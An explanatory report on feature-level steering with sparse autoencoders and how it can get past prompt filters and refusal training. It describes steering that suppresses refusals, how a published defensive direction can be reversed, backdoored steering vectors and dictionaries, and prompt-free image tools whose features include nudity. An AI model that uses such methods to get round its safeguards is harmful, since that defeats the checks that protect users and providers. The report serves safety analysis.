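# Feature-level steering as a way around prompt-based content filters

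## What are feature dictionaries, steering and content filters?

Feature-level steering changes a neural network's output by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs, rather than the instructions a user types. The user picks a concept from a list, such as cats or pirate speech, and turns it up or down. Researchers developed the technique to study how language and image models work, and some of them have put it on public websites. This matters for safety because providers rely partly on prompt filters, which accept or block a request based on its text, and turning a concept up doesn't change that text. How much it matters depends on how well steering works and on what other safeguards are in place.

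### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Raj (2026) steered four models in *How Far Can You Steer?*. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Many image models work similarly, with patches of a picture in place of tokens. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some entries rise and others fall, always in the same proportions.

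The best-known evidence that concepts correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 finding that subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The same difference vector therefore connects many male words to their female counterparts. Networks probably represent concepts this way partly because they consist largely of weighted sums, and a later layer can measure how far an activation lies along a direction with a single weighted sum. There are also proofs that standard training encourages this arrangement, but Lee and colleagues point out that they cover only a model's last layer.

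An activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which would score high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak". The number of concepts can also exceed the number of dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and the superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these directions to represent concepts. Because the directions overlap slightly, steering along one also moves the activation slightly along others.

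Not every concept is represented as a single direction. Lee and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also cite a study of two models that found a direction for the relation between countries and their capitals but none for the relation between companies and their chief executives. A concept without such a direction would be hard to strengthen by adding a single vector.

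### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Researchers usually look for concept directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the large model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Single entries of an activation are a poor guide to concepts because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic.

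The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights as long as x. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The outcome is the strength with which feature i is active. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

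x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the large model's activation space, b is another learned offset, and n is the number of features. Together, the directions make up the dictionary. Training feeds in a great many activations and adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ(x)‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, with λ setting its weight. The lengths ‖dᵢ‖ prevent the SAE from reducing the penalty by shrinking its strengths and stretching its directions to match. Without the penalty, an SAE with millions of features could reproduce an activation through almost any mixture of them. The penalty pushes it towards short descriptions that use few features, which people can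 often make sense of.

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. So a dictionary misses some of what a model represents and includes some features that do nothing.

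Later designs change the sparsity rule. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the penalty above also weakens the features that remain. TopK avoids this by keeping a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU by learning a threshold below which a feature counts as off. Under any of these rules, training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which does not ensure that the resulting features are the ones the model uses.

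Training produces directions without labels, so researchers have to work out what each feature represents. They collect the passages on which the feature is most active, ask a language model what the passages have in common, and test its description on passages it has not seen. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. For vision models, the standard method, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes it, combines a feature's activity over all positions in each image and shows the highest-scoring images to the labelling model.

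Labels can be wrong in ways that a quick look does not reveal. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelled variable name in a program, which suggested that it detected typos. Templeton and colleagues then found that it did not fire on typos in English prose but did fire on division by zero, so "errors in code" was the better label. Another problem for steering is that labels usually describe the inputs that activate a feature, while the feature's role also depends on how it affects the output, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis, which seems right.

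### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation at some layer:

x' = x + a·v

Here x is the activation the model computed, v is the chosen direction, a is the steering strength, and x' is what the next layer receives. The prompt and the model's weights do not change. The direction can be a dictionary entry dᵢ, or it can come from comparing activations on contrasting sets of examples, as Raj did. The second method needs no dictionary.

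Suppose that a layer computes only three numbers per token and that the direction for "the sea" is v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A word in a sentence about a holiday has the activation x = (2, 1, 0). Its reading for the sea is the dot product x · v = 2×0 + 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. Steering with a = 2 gives

x' = (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 2.2, 1.6)

and the sea reading rises to 2.2×0.6 + 1.6×0.8 = 2.6, an increase of exactly a. A concept that lies along the first axis keeps its reading of 2. But if "summer" lies along the second axis, its reading goes from 1 to 2.2 although nobody asked for more summer, because the two directions overlap. With a = 10 the result is (2, 7, 8). The sea reading is now 10.6 in an activation whose whole length is about 10.8, so little else is left in proportion. A negative strength works the other way: a = −0.6 gives (2, 0.64, −0.48), whose sea reading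 is zero.

Many steering interfaces have the user set a feature's new value, which is called clamping, instead of an amount to add. The two are nearly equivalent, since moving feature i from strength z to strength z' adds (z' − z)·dᵢ to the activation x if the program keeps the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild. Some programs drop that part. The version described in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) replaces x with the whole edited reconstruction, so the SAE's errors enter the model along with the steering. In the best-known example of clamping, a harmless one, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

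Choosing the strength is the difficult part of steering. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model and showed that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the strength grows. Words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than words that belong to it. This suggests a middle range in which the concept appears in the output and probability is still spread over a reasonable range of words. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on a few tokens. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

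*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a 2024 demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows the drawback. Goodfire asked Meta's open model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. A second model, Claude, gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style combined.

| Strength (Goodfire's scale) | Style | Facts about the galaxy |
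|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | No errors noted |
| About 0.5 | Full shift to pirate speech | Slow decline begins |
| 0.6 | Pirate speech | Mostly right, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1 | Pirate speech | Many wrong, with magnitudes in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Pirate speech | All wrong |

Claude still gave high marks at a strength of 1.4 because it had not been asked to check the facts. Goodfire did not know how steering damages factual recall. This result comes from one question and one feature, and the strength scale is specific to Goodfire's software. The company has since withdrawn the demo and the interface, from which it had removed features it considered harmful. But the pattern agrees with Raj's larger study of seven behaviours in four models. Raj chose strengths on one set of test questions and checked them on another. When Raj permitted a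 loss of one percentage point on three general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features steer much better than an earlier comparison had suggested, but that asking for a concept in the prompt is still a more effective way to get it into a text. People therefore have little reason to steer unless a filter or a trained refusal blocks the request.

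### The safeguards a request meets

The prompt filter comes first. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, tested some typical designs. One is a small language model that scores the whole prompt and blocks anything above 0.5. Another, LatentGuard, converts the prompt into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to stored lists for harmful concepts. It computes the prompt's list from the text alone, so it doesn't check the model's internals. OpenAI's moderation service gives a separate score for each category of harm. None of these scores depends on a or v, so a prompt about a holiday gets the same verdict at strength 0 and at strength 10.

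Next the request reaches the model, which refusal training has taught to decline harmful requests. Companies count this training separately from filters. For example, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists training methods under one heading and guardrails such as blocklists under another. Refusal training doesn't add a separate system to read the prompt. Whether the model declines depends on the activations it computes from the prompt, which steering changes. Researchers have also linked refusal to a specific direction in these activations, called the refusal direction.

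A probe can read the activations while the model computes. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of x and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, explains that probes are appealing because the model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra computation. The paper also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that runs a probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability. But the attacks Anthropic describes came in as text and didn't interfere with how the model computed its activations, so a good record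 against them is weak evidence about an attacker who edits the activations directly.

The output filter checks the finished text or image regardless of how it was produced, which makes it the most natural backstop against steering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a service in which a language model screens the request and a monitor examines all text and images going into the generator, then the picture before the user gets it. OpenAI tested the service's two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, the picture was harmless in 77.0% of cases, the checks blocked it in 21.9%, and a forbidden picture would have got through in 1.09%. A user who could steer the generator might reduce the share of harmless pictures, leaving the output check with more forbidden ones to catch.

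Image models can have another safeguard, concept erasure, which changes the model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which guide a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Erasure can act at different points in this process. *TEA* (2026) acts on the text encoder. Other methods act during noise removal, when they can use the half-finished picture as well as the prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that existing methods reduce the unwanted concept to a single text embedding, although judging whether a picture is sexual involves nudity, acts and poses, and where in the picture they appear. The point of intervention matters at least as much for steering, because a change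 confined to the text encoder takes effect before the image network starts and cannot remove a concept that someone adds later.

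## Who can steer a model, and which safeguards does each of them still meet?

A prompt filter's verdict depends only on the prompt, but a steered model's output also depends on the steering strength and direction. Approving a prompt therefore in effect approves everything the model can produce from it under any steering available to the user. A larger or more accurate classifier has the same limitation if it reads only the prompt.

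A prompt filter blocks a request because similar requests tend to lead to harmful outputs. Its developers normally check this relationship on an unsteered model. Steering makes the output depend less on the prompt, so the prompt becomes a less reliable way to predict whether the output will be harmful. How much less reliable depends on what the user is steering for.

### Steering for content and steering against refusal

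In what this report calls the content route, a user can steer the model towards the unwanted concept and write a harmless prompt, or no prompt at all. A prompt filter then has nothing to block, because the unwanted concept comes from the steering. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* gives a harmless example from a public demo. Someone steers Google's Gemma 3 27B towards expense management and asks about the weather without mentioning expenses, and the model answers that fluctuating temperatures are a lot like fluctuating reimbursement cycles.

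Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured how reliably steering alone can determine what kind of question a model writes. The prompt gave only a topic and asked for one question about it. Steering was used to produce one of seven kinds, including questions about causes, evidence and alternatives, and a second model classified the results. With Gemma 2 9B, in the better of two set-ups, 80% to 100% of the questions were of the intended kind, depending on the kind. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was above 90% for four kinds and roughly 60% to 70% for the other three. These are best-case figures, because Morise reports the most successful steering strength for each kind among those that kept the text fluent.

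Steering probably supplies only coarse content in most cases, such as the kind of question. A few feature strengths can give a text a theme or a tone, but they can't specify a detailed technical question as a sentence can. Supplying content through features therefore seems a weak way around filters for harms that depend on exact instructions. It seems more effective where the theme itself is harmful, as with sexual or hateful material. Image generation seems especially exposed, since some tools let people paint concepts onto a canvas without writing a prompt.

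The alternative, the refusal route, is to leave the harmful request in the prompt and steer only to make the model less likely to decline it. The prompt filter receives the same text as it would without steering, so it is just as likely to block it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) weakened refusals by steering with a harmless feature while the harmful requests stayed in the prompt, even on a hosted interface whose provider reported filtering inputs and outputs. A prompt filter can therefore work here, but it has to be a good one, because providers can no longer count on refusal training to make the model decline requests the filter misses.

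A user can also combine the routes by putting part of the request in the prompt and adding the rest through steering. The filter's chance of catching the request then depends on how much of the harmful meaning is in the prompt.

Both kinds of control have legitimate uses. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire advertised adjustments that it said prompting alone could not achieve, such as 20% more balloons in a picture. It also offered developers models that would engage in ways they previously would not. A game company might reasonably want this for a villain, so a provider can't treat every attempt to reduce refusals as an attack.

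### What is left when the prompt filter sees nothing

In the content route, refusal training may still have some effect. The layers after the steering point compute from the altered activations, so a language model steered strongly towards a forbidden subject might refuse to continue. But the prompt contains no harmful request to refuse, and many image generators draw whatever their inputs describe. A probe placed after the steering point can in principle detect the added concept, and the output filter remains the natural final safeguard.

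*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a module for image models that sits directly after the text encoder. The module scores each token for harmfulness and alters the high-scoring tokens most, leaving the rest of the prompt largely unchanged. This can catch a euphemism that a word list would miss. Like erasure in the text encoder, the module acts before the image network, so it cannot remove a concept that steering adds there. Qiu and colleagues designed it for a commercial service whose attackers can only submit prompts, so they did not set out to defend against steering.

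They also describe the SafetyChecker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. It compares the finished picture with 17 explicit concepts and replaces the picture with a black image if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that output checks miss content their detectors don't cover. A provider that relies on an output filter to catch what its prompt filter misses should therefore test that output filter on steered pictures, which may look different from the ones its developers had in mind.

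### Three levels of access

Someone who downloads open weights controls the whole program and can choose not to run prompt filters, output filters or probes, which are separate software. Refusal training and concept erasure are harder to leave out when they have changed the weights, but the user can steer against them or retrain the model. Making a feature dictionary takes expertise and computing power, though for many open models somebody has already published one. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, and reported that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

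A hosted steering interface keeps the model on the provider's computers, so the user can change only what the interface exposes. These services differ a good deal in how much that is:

- Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for studying the internals of models, had a searchable collection of more than 50 million features and vectors as of November 2026. Users can steer chat and reasoning models with these or with vectors of their own, set the strength freely, and do all of it through an API.
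- Ramp Labs accepts any concept that a user names and builds a vector for it, but offers only three preset strengths.
- Goodfire not only removed harmful features from its now withdrawn interface but also filtered what went in and came out. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and the company decided case by case.

The form of the steering input affects what a provider can check. If the user types a concept, as at Ramp Labs, the provider can run a text filter on it as well as on the prompt. A feature from a fixed dictionary has a label that the provider can screen, although the label may be wrong. A custom vector is only a list of numbers, so to judge it the provider has to compare it with known directions or see what it does to the model.

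Neuronpedia's terms of use forbid illegal activity, though its operators write that they aren't sure how anyone could use the site for it. That is a weak rule for an interface that accepts custom vectors. But the site's models are open ones such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which users could steer on their own computers with no filter. For these models, a hosted interface mainly saves people from needing the hardware and doing the programming. If a company let users freely steer a model whose weights it kept private, it would give them control they could not get elsewhere, and its safeguards would matter much more.

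At the third level, users of an ordinary chat or image service write prompts but can't control a or v. Every safeguard the provider runs applies to them, and the gap between g(p) and M(p, a, v) disappears as long as the provider tests its filter on the model it serves.

| Safeguard | Open weights at home | Hosted steering interface | Ordinary service without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Only if the user runs one | Can block a harmful request in the prompt; misses content that steering adds | Applies to every request |
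| Refusal training | Present in the weights, but steering can weaken it | Present, but steering can weaken it | Applies in full unless the provider's own steering weakens it |
| Probe | Only if the user runs one | Available to the provider, though steering may alter what it reads | Available to the provider |
| Output filter | Only if the user runs one | Checks the result whatever the steering | Checks every result |
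| Concept erasure in image models | Present if the released weights include it; steering or retraining may undo it | Depends on whether it acts before or after the steering | Applies to every prompt |
| Limits on features and strengths | None | Set by the provider | Not needed |

The hosted column lists what a provider can do. Practice varies most in this column, because a small research site and a commercial API may offer similar controls with very different checks.

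### Does a success with steering mean that a prompt would work too?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that there is almost never a prompt that puts a model into the same state as steering does. Researchers often cite steering experiments as evidence that refusal training is fragile, but the results can't be applied to ordinary chat services on the assumption that users could, in principle, find an equivalent prompt.

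The proof begins with a count. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts. At a given layer, these prompts produce finitely many activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation away from its point, and the question is whether it can land on another one. For any two prompts, consider the squared distance

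D(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + a·v(Θ))‖²

Here Θ is the set of all the model's weights, r is the first prompt's activation just before steering adds the vector, and r′ is an activation that the second prompt produces without steering. The direction v also depends on Θ, because researchers usually obtain it from the model's activations. A prompt that reproduced the steered state would make D zero.

For common model designs, D is an analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in it. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any pair of prompts, weights at which D is not zero. They use earlier work to extend the result from random weights to trained ones. An attacker could choose a vector that forces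 a match at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for three small open models. Their search algorithm recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations in every case, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. When they made it choose the nearest tokens instead, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model then gave its unsteered answer.

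The theorem, however, concerns only exact equality between internal states. Adding a vector of negligible length would also produce a state that no prompt can match, although the model's answer would stay the same. Two different internal states can also lead to the same harmful answer. In the experiments, some prompts got past refusals even though they moved the activations further from the steered ones. The result therefore supports measuring weakness to prompts and weakness to steering separately, but it doesn't show that chat services are safe from anything steering can produce.

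In one of the paper's comparisons, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against disturbances to its activations answered none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text attack. Under steering, its harmful compliance rate was 91%, according to a check that looks for certain phrases in the answers. A provider who tested only prompts would have concluded that this model was very robust, which would be fair for a chat service but badly wrong for a steering interface.

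### Misuse, accidents and tampering

A person who wants harmful output will choose the level of access with the fewest obstacles, and will leave the filters out when running a model at home. But people can also weaken a safeguard by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors reliably changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal training, and that the effect grew with the size of the model. The same vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Someone who steers a home model towards a different style could therefore make it less safe, and might notice only the extra refusals.

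Someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident has no reason to turn off an output filter, so a filter that ships with the model and runs by default can protect them, even though it can't stop a deliberate attacker. Software for steering open models could also rerun a standard refusal test after each change and warn the user if the result got worse.

Providers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and for all its users at once. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, consider a developer who adds a fixed steering vector to a model for everyone, while attackers can only type prompts and read the answers. They tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using one vector meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another meant to make the models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma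 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. But steering also made the models more vulnerable to harmful prompts, with attack success rates above 80% in some tests.

A developer who steers a model for compliance might expect it to refuse less, but the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with safety, also reduced refusals. An ordinary service therefore keeps the full benefit of refusal training only if its provider doesn't weaken it, and users may not know that the service uses steering. The provider is well placed to find the problem because it can run its usual safety tests on the steered model before release.

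Third parties are also a risk, because the steering vectors and dictionaries they share can carry hidden changes to a model's behaviour. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for vectors, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows it for dictionaries.

### The same direction works both ways

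Defenders also use steering, and the directions they find are useful to attackers. If a defender can use a direction to subtract a concept, a user who has that direction can add the concept by reversing the sign of the steering strength, as in the earlier example of "the sea".

A safeguard that relies on steering can also be steered in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a defence for Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The researchers looked for features that mediate refusal and clamped them to high values so that the model would decline more unsafe prompts. Low values dampen the same features, so publishing them as a defence also shows people which features to turn down.

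Adding and subtracting a direction don't have equal and opposite effects on the output. Subtraction has a natural stopping point, where the reading for the concept reaches zero, whereas someone adding a concept can continue until the output becomes incoherent. Adding a direction may also achieve little if the model never learned much about the concept. These differences affect how well each use works, but a defender can't rely on them to keep a published direction harmless.

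A hosted interface can restrict steering to one direction. It could, for instance, offer a slider that reduces violence in a picture and stops at zero. A published vector can't be restricted this way, because anyone who has it can multiply it by −1. Morise, who also steered a model towards safer answers to jailbreak prompts, warns that the opposite sign may make behaviour less safe and recommends safeguards that process the output. This is sound advice for a hosted interface, where the output is filtered whichever sign is used. It offers much less protection when both the weights and the direction are public, because users can then choose not to run the filter.

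## What has been shown with image models?

The clearest public examples of the content route are in image models. Since 2024, researchers have released tools that let people create or edit pictures by turning features up and down, in one case without typing anything. The tools work well for harmless subjects such as dogs and boats, and at least one of the dictionaries behind them also contains features for nudity and injury. But the researchers didn't measure how often the tools could produce prohibited pictures.

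### A public library of picture features

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE on the output of CLIP, a network that summarises a whole picture in one list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings each had 1,280 entries and came from 1.4 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection for object recognition.

The resulting dictionary has 163,840 features, but about 105,000 of them are dead. The other 58,000, or 35%, include features for dog breeds, times of day, emotions, artistic styles and the presence of two of something. The SAE explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings. This figure is hard to interpret because Daujotas didn't report how many features are active for a typical picture, and an SAE can rebuild almost any embedding if it uses enough features.

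To edit a picture, the program computes the picture's embedding with CLIP, and the SAE converts the embedding into feature strengths that the user can change. The program then rebuilds the embedding from the new strengths and adds back whatever the SAE failed to capture, because pictures looked worse without it. Finally, Kandinsky 2.2, an open diffusion model, draws a new picture from the edited embedding.

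This process starts from a picture, so a prompt filter has no text to check. A filter on uploads would check only the original picture, which can be harmless. *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP* describes the hope of steering image generation "without using any prompting", so that people could make fine adjustments without describing them in words.

Daujotas tested the features by applying each one strongly to the same template picture. A human reviewer judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 results clearly showed the intended change. The features that failed mostly stood for things like text or compression artefacts. Google's Gemini wrote the features' labels, and the reviewer rated 63% of another 200 as good or great. Both figures rest on human judgement of small samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a feature can change pictures reliably even if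 its label describes it badly.

Screening features by their labels will therefore miss some harmful features and remove some harmless ones. For example, Gemini had labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but a reader of the post found that it seemed to represent casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses.

In informal tests, Daujotas found that relatively untrained users could learn to move a subject from one photograph to another or change the time of day with the tool, and that they could stack hundreds of edits. Reports of good picture quality are based on impressions from these tests and on selected examples, not on measurements.

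### What does withholding links achieve?

Daujotas found features for nudity, kink, and sickness and injury, among other things. The post mentions these features but doesn't link to them, which spares casual readers explicit or upsetting pictures and avoids giving the merely curious a ready-made control. Those are reasonable aims for a research post.

Leaving out the links does little to stop a determined person, because Daujotas also published the SAE's weights and a notebook for trying out edits. The download contains every direction in the dictionary, including those the post doesn't link to. People who use these dictionaries routinely work out what directions stand for, so finding the unlinked ones would mainly take some extra time. Daujotas also doesn't mention removing the features from the library or the playground.

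Deleting the directions before release would be a stronger measure, but it might not be enough. Daujotas noticed that a picture typically has many active features that seem to encode similar concepts. Deleting the most obvious feature for nudity could leave others that produce some of the same effect.

### Painting onto the activations

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) introduced Paint With Ember, a public app that replaced most of the prompt with a canvas. The app used SDXL-Turbo, a relative of Stable Diffusion with 3.5 billion parameters. This model needs only one to four steps of noise removal, so the picture could change almost as quickly as the user painted.

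The app worked on an early part of the image network that determines what goes in the foreground and background. There, SDXL-Turbo divides the picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and computes an activation for each of the 256 patches. Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these activations. The SAE uses an average of about ten features to describe each patch.

A whole picture can have hundreds of active features, which is too many to paint with. Goodfire therefore grouped them into larger units, called factors, by a method known as non-negative matrix factorisation. The method approximates one large table by the product of two smaller ones:

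F ≈ S × B

F has a row for each of the 256 patches and a column for each of the 10,240 features, and each entry is the strength of a feature in a patch. S has a row for each patch and a column for each factor, and each entry is the strength of a factor in a patch. B has a row for each factor and a column for each feature, so each row gives the mix of features that makes up a factor. No entry in S or B can be negative, so factors can't cancel each other out. This tends to make each factor correspond to a visible part of the picture.

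For example, a picture might have four patches and three features: fur, whiskers and grass. The first two patches show a cat and have feature strengths (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0). The other two show a lawn and both have (0, 0, 3). Two factors describe this picture exactly. The "cat" factor has the recipe (2, 1, 0) and appears at strengths 1 and 2 in the first two patches. The "lawn" factor has the recipe (0, 0, 3) and appears at strength 1 in the last two. If a user paints the cat factor onto the third patch at strength 1, the patch's features become (2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (2, 1, 3). If the user then erases the lawn factor there, (2, 1, 0) remains.

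Painting, dragging and erasing in the app changed S in this way. Users could also change B, for example to make a sailing boat more like a ship with large sails. Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually divided a picture most intuitively. One scene, for instance, split into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

A factor can represent something that no single feature does. The dictionary had no feature for a complete cat's head, but a blend of several features produced a complete head. Painting with only the strongest of those features produced an odd creature. Blocking a list of features may therefore not be enough for a provider to block a forbidden concept, since users might assemble it from features that look harmless individually. Goodfire demonstrated this only with cats, so it is unclear how well it works for prohibited content.

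### Pictures without a prompt

Goodfire reported that image generation worked well without a prompt, when only the painted activations guided the model. In the public app, the prompt only set the style. Goodfire had tried open-ended prompts in earlier versions, but they could conflict with the canvas in confusing ways, and users enjoyed the app more when prompts were restricted. Goodfire did not give safety as a reason for the restriction.

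Users could not describe a subject in words, but this restriction is a weak safeguard against forbidden subjects because the subject came from the canvas. The prompt might contain no more than "watercolour". Goodfire's is the clearest public demonstration of the content route, although it used harmless subjects and gave no success rates.

Pictures of real people seem less exposed to this workaround. When a prompt names a person, SDXL-Turbo uses general features for a human face at the point where the app intervened, and later layers take the person's likeness from the prompt. A canvas without a prompt would therefore probably produce a face, but not a particular person's. Someone who wanted a forbidden picture of a particular person would still have to type the name, where a filter could catch it. This is an inference from what Goodfire observed, and the protection has gaps, because Goodfire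 was surprised to find features at the same point for some very specific things, including Munch's *The Scream*, the Oval Office and the film character Buzz Lightyear.

A dictionary may also work beyond the model it came from. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, a website from the Swiss university EPFL, lets visitors adjust features of SDXL-Turbo with sliders. The EPFL team trained the dictionaries on pictures generated in one step and found that the features also worked, without further training, when SDXL-Turbo took four steps and in the slower SDXL base model. Daujotas likewise expected the CLIP features to carry over to other diffusion models that take CLIP embeddings. So a company that builds on open components and lets users steer can't assume that no dictionary exists for its model just because it hasn't published one.

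### What Goodfire said about content

Goodfire described the design of Paint With Ember in detail but mentioned no content filter, no removal of features and no rules about what people could paint. Its general website rules, the *Terms of Use* (2024), date from the September before the app came out. They allow only lawful use and forbid harming or exploiting minors, for example by exposing them to inappropriate content, but have no specific rule against explicit or violent pictures of adults. They also ban conduct that Goodfire decides may harm the company or its users, and allow it to end anyone's access for any reason.

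Goodfire wrote those terms for a website in general, so they barely cover steering. But the features it removed from its language-model interface included ones for explicit material, so the company clearly knew about the risk. It may have taken similar steps in the image app, but it didn't describe any in the launch post.

Any such step would have covered only the app. Goodfire also offers the SDXL-Turbo dictionary as a public download, last updated in May 2025.

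### Using the same control to remove nudity

Feature steering can also make image models safer. Daujotas reported, in reply to a reader, that rules based on features worked "pretty well" when applied during generation. A rule could ban a feature entirely or only in combination with another, for example to keep natural disasters out of pictures of certain subjects. Daujotas gave no figures, but later researchers measured how well a similar idea worked.

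Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To remove a concept, the user describes it in words. The SAE converts the description into features, and the program subtracts the corresponding directions from the numbers that represent the prompt. The image network then generates the image from the changed numbers. Removing another concept requires no further training.

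The main test used I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 17.8% of the ordinary model's pictures and 0.36% of those made with steering. However, Kim and Ghadiyaram also used these prompts to train the SAE and compare settings, so the result probably overstates how well steering works.

Four sets of adversarial prompts, which the SAE had not seen in training, provide a harder test. Depending on the set, 70% to 99% of the unsteered model's pictures contained nudity, compared with 2% to 7% with steering. MACE, a concept erasure method that retrains the model, averaged 1.7% across these sets, compared with 4.3% for steering, but its pictures matched ordinary prompts less well.

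The method was much less successful with violence. In the best configuration Kim and Ghadiyaram reported, a classifier still found violence in about 44% of the pictures generated from 750 prompts designed to elicit it. Violence may be harder to capture because it can involve weapons, injuries, or just how people stand in relation to each other. A good result for nudity therefore doesn't mean the method will work for a provider's other rules.

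Removing nudity caused little visible loss of quality in pictures that were harmless to begin with. In a study with 22 volunteers and 50 pairs of such pictures, participants preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time, and chose neither the rest of the time. Steering added about 0.14 seconds to the three seconds it takes to generate a picture. However, Kim and Ghadiyaram noticed that higher steering strengths could change details that should have stayed the same, such as the style of a bench.

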